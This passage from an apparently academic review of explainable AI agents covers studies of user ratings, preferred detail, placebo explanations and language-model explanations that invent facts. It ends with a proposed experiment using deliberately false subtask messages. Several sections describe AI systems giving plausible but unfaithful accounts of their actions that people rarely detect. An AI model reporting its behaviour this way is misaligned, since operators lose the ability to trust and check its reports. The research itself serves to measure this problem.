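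A more realistic experiment would run for several weeks during people's ordinary work. With their consent, researchers could plant occasional errors in the agent's output, vary its explanations, and count how many errors people catch when they haven't just been reminded to look.

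## Ratings, preferences and false explanations

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than counting the errors they catch, which requires planted faults, many participants and a lot of time. Their answers are good evidence about some things, such as whether the explanation is too long, but poor evidence about whether it is true, because the reader usually has no way to check.

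### What questionnaires measure

Singh and colleagues asked participants to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee, and also gave them questionnaires on satisfaction and trust. On the satisfaction questionnaire, people rated seven positive statements about the explanation from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The trust questionnaire had eight statements, such as "I am wary of the tool". In this study, the people who did better with the extra pictures also reported more satisfaction and trust.

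Ratings and performance don't always match, however. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured both in a study with 286 participants. Each person answered 14 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Most questions asked them to infer something about an imaginary person's preferences or plans. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other seven also saw an explanation, such as a small decision tree, three similar cases or the probability of each answer. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when a suggestion was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

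Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements on a seven-point scale, including "I understood the agent's reasoning" and "The explanations were useful". Totals can range from 30 to 210, and someone who is neutral about every statement scores 120. The highest average was 177, for explanations that described how the story would have to change to make another answer the most likely. Answer probabilities scored lowest, at 145. The group that received no explanations averaged 158, so on average they agreed with favourable statements about explanations they had never seen. They may have counted the suggested answers as explanations, or they may just tend to agree with survey statements. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison group.

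The kind of explanation affected these ratings but had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, trust or how often people accepted the agent's advice. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences. Across all participants, the ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy between people. The correlation with accuracy is weak support for Silva and colleagues' suggestion that explainability improves performance, because people who found the questions easy may have rated everything more generously. People's impressions were a poor guide to how well they had done, as in the Ms. Pac-Man study, where many confident answers were wrong.

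### How much detail people want

Questionnaires are better suited to finding out how much people want to be told, since only they can answer that. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people each work with an agent to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in a given order. The partners couldn't see each other, so they coordinated by text. In one session, the agent reported only what it saw and did, such as which room it was going to. In the other, it also gave its goal, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". The agent's program stored its goals explicitly, so these messages gave its actual goals.

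The teams took 596 seconds with the goals and 593 without them, so there is no sign that the goals saved time, although the experiment was small enough to miss a saving of a minute. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, because people could usually work out the goal from the action. But when the agent gave its goals, 15 of the 16 people said that it provided just enough information, and when it didn't, 10 said that it provided too little. People also agreed more strongly that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing when it gave its goals, with a rating of 6.1 out of 7 instead of 5.1.

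They also report a correlation of −0.55 between people's ratings of their team and its actual performance when the agent gave its goals. They take this to mean that people judged their teams badly. However, they measured performance in seconds, where lower is better, and they don't state that they reversed the scale. If they didn't, the correlation means that people judged their teams fairly well.

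An agent with explicit goals can store them as a tree, with the overall goal at the top, subgoals below it and actions at the bottom. A program can use this tree to explain an action in several ways. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested three of them in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* in 2010, with an agent that cooks pancakes. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, the terms in which programmers specify such agents.) The program could give the goal directly above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or what the agent would do next. Thirty people, ten for each kind of explanation, rated the explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness.

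Participants rated explanations that gave the goal above the action slightly higher on average, but the best explanation depended on the action. For some actions, they gave higher ratings to explanations that said what came next. Participants also built their own explanations from parts of the tree, and Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seems to need at least one element besides the goal. For a step in a fixed sequence, they recommend adding the condition that made the step possible. The cooking agent might then say, "I am fetching a dish to serve the soup, because the soup is ready."

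Other researchers have found similar variation. In *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior* (2009), instructors who judged explanations for trainees preferred different kinds for different actions. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer asked 20 trainees to compare four kinds of explanation, and used the answers to discuss when to give each. Kopecka, Such and Luck examined how the usefulness of a household robot's explanations depends on the person, for instance on how rational they think the robot is. One sentence template is therefore unlikely to suit every case. HA2 has only a dozen subtasks, so people could rate two or three wordings of each in a single session.

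In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) tried to match the detail in a robot's explanations to the listener automatically. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, and the robot explained how it planned to get them out. It began with a general cause, such as a power cut, and added details, such as a locked door or a dead elevator, only as needed for the listener to see why its plan made sense. The researchers compared this with one method that gave all the details in an order meant to be easy to follow, and another that gave them gradually as the robot carried out its plan.

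The robot's plan deliberately included some random actions, so 3 of its 36 actions were questionable. People questioned 3.2 actions on average with the new method, compared with 4.7 when the details were spread out and 7.2 when the robot gave them all in order. They also reported the lowest mental demand with the new method. These results are encouraging, but an average close to three doesn't show that people questioned the right three actions. The new method also gave only about four explanations per scenario, while the others gave about nine, so people may have benefited from hearing less rather than from the hierarchy.

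### How people explain plans themselves

Researchers can also learn what detail people want by having them write the explanations. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning problems, such as delivering meat and cereal by truck, along with the best plan for each. For each problem, participants explained why each of two restrictions, such as having to use a different truck, made the plan slower or the problem impossible. They wrote 160 explanations, most of them a couple of sentences long.

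The researchers wanted to know whether people explain by abstraction, which here means removing a detail of the problem so that it becomes less constrained. If removing a detail makes the restricted plan as good as the original one, that detail explains the difference. They measure this by

$$\text{convergence} = 1 - \frac{|M(\pi_\alpha) - M(\pi^c_\alpha)|}{|M(\pi) - M(\pi^c)|},$$

where $M$ is the cost of a plan (such as the time it takes), $\pi$ is the original plan, $\pi^c$ is the plan under the restriction, and $\alpha$ marks the same two plans after removing the detail. As an invented example, suppose that the cooking agent needs 20 seconds to serve a soup from the left pot and 30 from the right pot, because a counter is in the way. If both would take 20 seconds without the counter, the convergence is 1 and the counter is the whole explanation. If the right pot would still take 24 seconds,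 the convergence is 0.6.

Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94%) corresponded to at least one abstraction. People gave a cause in 123 of the 160 and only described how the plans differed in the other 37. Just under half of the 151 relied on a single detail. The 94% is less striking because almost any reason counts under this definition. For example, "The rover has to drive further" counts because removing the driving time narrows the gap. The definition also concerns which details people mention, not whether they prefer to talk about subtasks or movements. The study therefore supports giving a short, decisive reason, such as "I am using the left pot because the counter blocks the other one", but it doesn't show how people would describe the action itself.

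People also gave false reasons themselves. The researchers extracted 265 abstractions from the explanations, and 48 of them (18%) made no difference to the gap between the plans. In a problem about a satellite, people often blamed the time it took to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. Participants gave these plausible but false reasons even though they had a description of the problem and both plans in front of them. If an agent's explanation had contained the same mistake, they would probably have accepted it.

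### Whether people notice invented content

In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had a language model explain the behaviour of two simulated rescuers, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats the victims underneath, as they searched 20 rooms. The rescuers followed one of three strategies: dealing with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, exploring every room first, or ignoring everything and following a fixed route. For some explanations, the researchers fitted a decision tree to the rescuer's behaviour and gave the language model the rules that led to the action being explained. For others, they gave it a sample of the rescuer's past moves. Half of the explanations based on past moves contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning.

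Forty people then compared pairs of explanations and chose the more helpful one, making 1,106 choices. They could see what the agent did next, so they had some chance to check the explanations. They preferred explanations based on rules to those based on past moves, and this preference was about as strong when the latter contained invented content as when they did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have missed the inventions, or may have noticed them and still found the explanations equally helpful. The later version of this work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, reports that laypeople tend to struggle to identify invented facts, which favours the first interpretation.

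The invented explanations were probably hard to notice because they were sensible. The researchers looked at situations in which both kinds of engineer would make the same move, one to clear rubble and the other to explore. When the agent was exploring, the language model identified this in 90% of cases if it was given the rules, and never if it was given only past moves or no information about the agent's behavior. Without the rules, it explained the move as a step towards clearing rubble at once, as a good rescuer might do.

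People often made the same assumption. In a separate test, ten participants could ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it cleared rubble at once. Readers have no reason to object to a false explanation that matches their expectations. In the kitchen, when a soup is nearly finished, a language model may wrongly write "I am fetching a dish", and a partner will believe it because a good cook would do the same.

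### Empty and misleading explanations

Some researchers have given people bad explanations on purpose. They often cite an older experiment by Langer and others, in which a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. For a small copying job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, 93% agreed.

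In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebo explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight. One group received no explanations. The second read placebo explanations, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values.

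| | No explanation | Placebo | "Real" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo therefore changed what people did as well as what they said, although the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The placebo also had some content. In the text for meals, people read that the recommended dish would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and some chose the salad for that reason. The "real" explanations weren't faithful either, because the app was a mock-up with no working algorithm. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with a placebo as well as with no explanation, so that researchers can separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given any reason at all.

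Bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI system, whether a song had been a winner or a loser at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. People have opinions about songs, but few can check a calorie calculation in their heads. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an experiment with 162 participants, was motivated by the concern that explanations of wrong outputs are most likely to mislead users who can hardly judge those outputs themselves.

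People can also underestimate a system's accuracy when its explanations make little sense to them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found this with an image classifier, regardless of the accuracy people had observed. People may therefore trust an agent that makes up sensible reasons more than one that accurately reports odd ones.

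These experiments concern single decisions rather than agents that act over many steps. In a kitchen, people can see within seconds whether the agent goes to the dishes, so false messages should be easier to catch than in a nutrition app, where the mother would need months to find out whether the plan had worked. But the people in Zhang and colleagues' study also saw what happened next, and invented content still didn't affect their preferences. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people deliberately false subtask messages.

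### Faithful or not, helpful or not

The table gives a case from the kitchen for each combination of faithfulness and usefulness.

| | Helps the partner | Doesn't help the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The agent is behind a wall and reports, correctly, that it is taking soup from the pot. The partner clears the way to the serving window. | The agent reports the same thing while the partner is standing next to it and watching. |
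| Unfaithful | The manager has picked "pick up onion", but the worker ignores this and goes for a dish because the soup is ready. A language model that sees only the kitchen writes "I am fetching a dish", and the partner leaves the dishes to the agent. | The same language model writes "I am fetching a dish" when the agent is really going for an onion. Nobody fetches a dish, and the soup waits. |

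Operators may be least prepared for a message that is helpful but unfaithful. It works as long as the agent behaves as expected, so people learn to rely on it, and it then fails when the agent does something unusual. In a similar case from the rescue study, the language model predicted more than half of the next moves of the agent with the fixed route from a pattern in its past moves, but never identified the reason for the moves.

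Faithful explanations can also fail to help when they are hard to use. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes caused by a driving agent, and changes to the agent's earlier actions that would have avoided them. Such explanations can be correct, but they did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures, a task that required reasoning about long chains of events.

### A study that tests both properties

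One experiment could test both faithfulness and usefulness. It would need a cooking agent that normally finishes one subtask before starting another, because HA2's subtasks can change too fast for anyone to read.

1. Check the agent before recruiting anyone. The logs should show that its messages name the manager's current choice and that it usually completes the subtask it announces. Subtask swaps should show that the worker carries out whichever subtask it receives. The researcher might require 90% on each measure. If the worker ignores its subtask, the "true" messages will be true only of the manager, and the experiment can't show what faithful explanations are worth.
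2. Record about 40 clips of play, each around 20 seconds long. In ten of them, plant a mistake. The researcher can force a bad choice by setting the subtask by hand, for example so that the agent leaves an onion on a counter while a pot needs one. The researcher can also override the worker's movements, so that it bungles a sensible subtask.
3. Assign each person to one of four groups, which all watch the same clips. The groups see no messages, the true subtask, a subtask taken from another run, or the true subtask after a delay. Warn everyone who sees messages that some may be wrong, and tell them afterwards what they saw.
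4. In 20 clips without mistakes, pause and ask for a prediction that the true message doesn't give away, such as the agent's next subtask or its route if someone blocks the way.
5. In the other 20 clips, half of which contain a mistake, ask people to press a button when the agent does something wrong. Count the mistakes they catch and their false alarms separately.
6. At the end, collect ratings of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Also ask what percentage of the messages matched the agent's behaviour, and compare the answers with the log.

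Each person should see only one kind of message, because someone who notices that one message is false may distrust the true ones. About 63 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, by the earlier sample-size formula.

The messages from another run should come from the same agent in the same kitchen, so that they have the same wording and arrive equally often. Some of them will be right by luck. If the agent spends a share $p_i$ of its time on subtask $i$, and the two runs are unrelated, the chance that a borrowed message names the current subtask is

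$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

With invented shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, this comes to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30%. The researcher should report this figure and base most of the predictions on moments when the borrowed message is wrong. The median subtask length is a sensible delay for the delayed messages, since half of the subtasks will then have ended before their message appears.

The table gives the most likely meaning of each result, where "better" refers to predictions and error-catching unless it mentions only one of them.

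| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| True messages are better than both no messages and borrowed ones | People use what the message reveals about the current moment |
| True and borrowed messages are equally good, and both are better than none | Any message makes people pay more attention, or teaches them which subtasks the agent has |
| All four groups do equally well | People ignore the messages or can already see what they need |
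| Borrowed messages are worse than none | People rely on the messages and don't notice that they are false |
| Delayed messages are as good as true ones | People learn the agent's habits from the messages, so exact timing matters little |
| Delayed messages are worse than none | Late messages mislead people, and the display should remove them sooner |
| True messages are worse than none | Reading costs people more attention than the information is worth |
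| True messages improve predictions but not error-catching | People follow the agent more easily but don't question its choices |
| True messages increase both caught mistakes and false alarms | People may have become more suspicious, not better at telling good behaviour from bad |

Suppose that people predict correctly 50% of the time without messages, 68% with true ones, 56% with delayed ones and 44% with borrowed ones. True messages then raise accuracy by 18 points, delay removes two-thirds of that gain, and false messages make predictions worse than having no messages. If the three groups with messages give similar ratings for understanding and trust, a designer who relied on ratings would have had no reason to choose the true messages. If the group with borrowed messages gives much lower ratings, people do notice false subtasks in this kitchen, and ratings could serve as an easy first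 check there.

The borrowed messages are often obviously wrong, so this design doesn't show whether a faithful message is better than one that is only plausible. A fifth group could test that, using messages from a language model that sees only the screen. The clips should include many moments when the manager picks something a good cook would not. If the plausible messages do as well as the true ones at ordinary moments but worse at these unusual ones, the difference measures how much faithfulness helps the operator.
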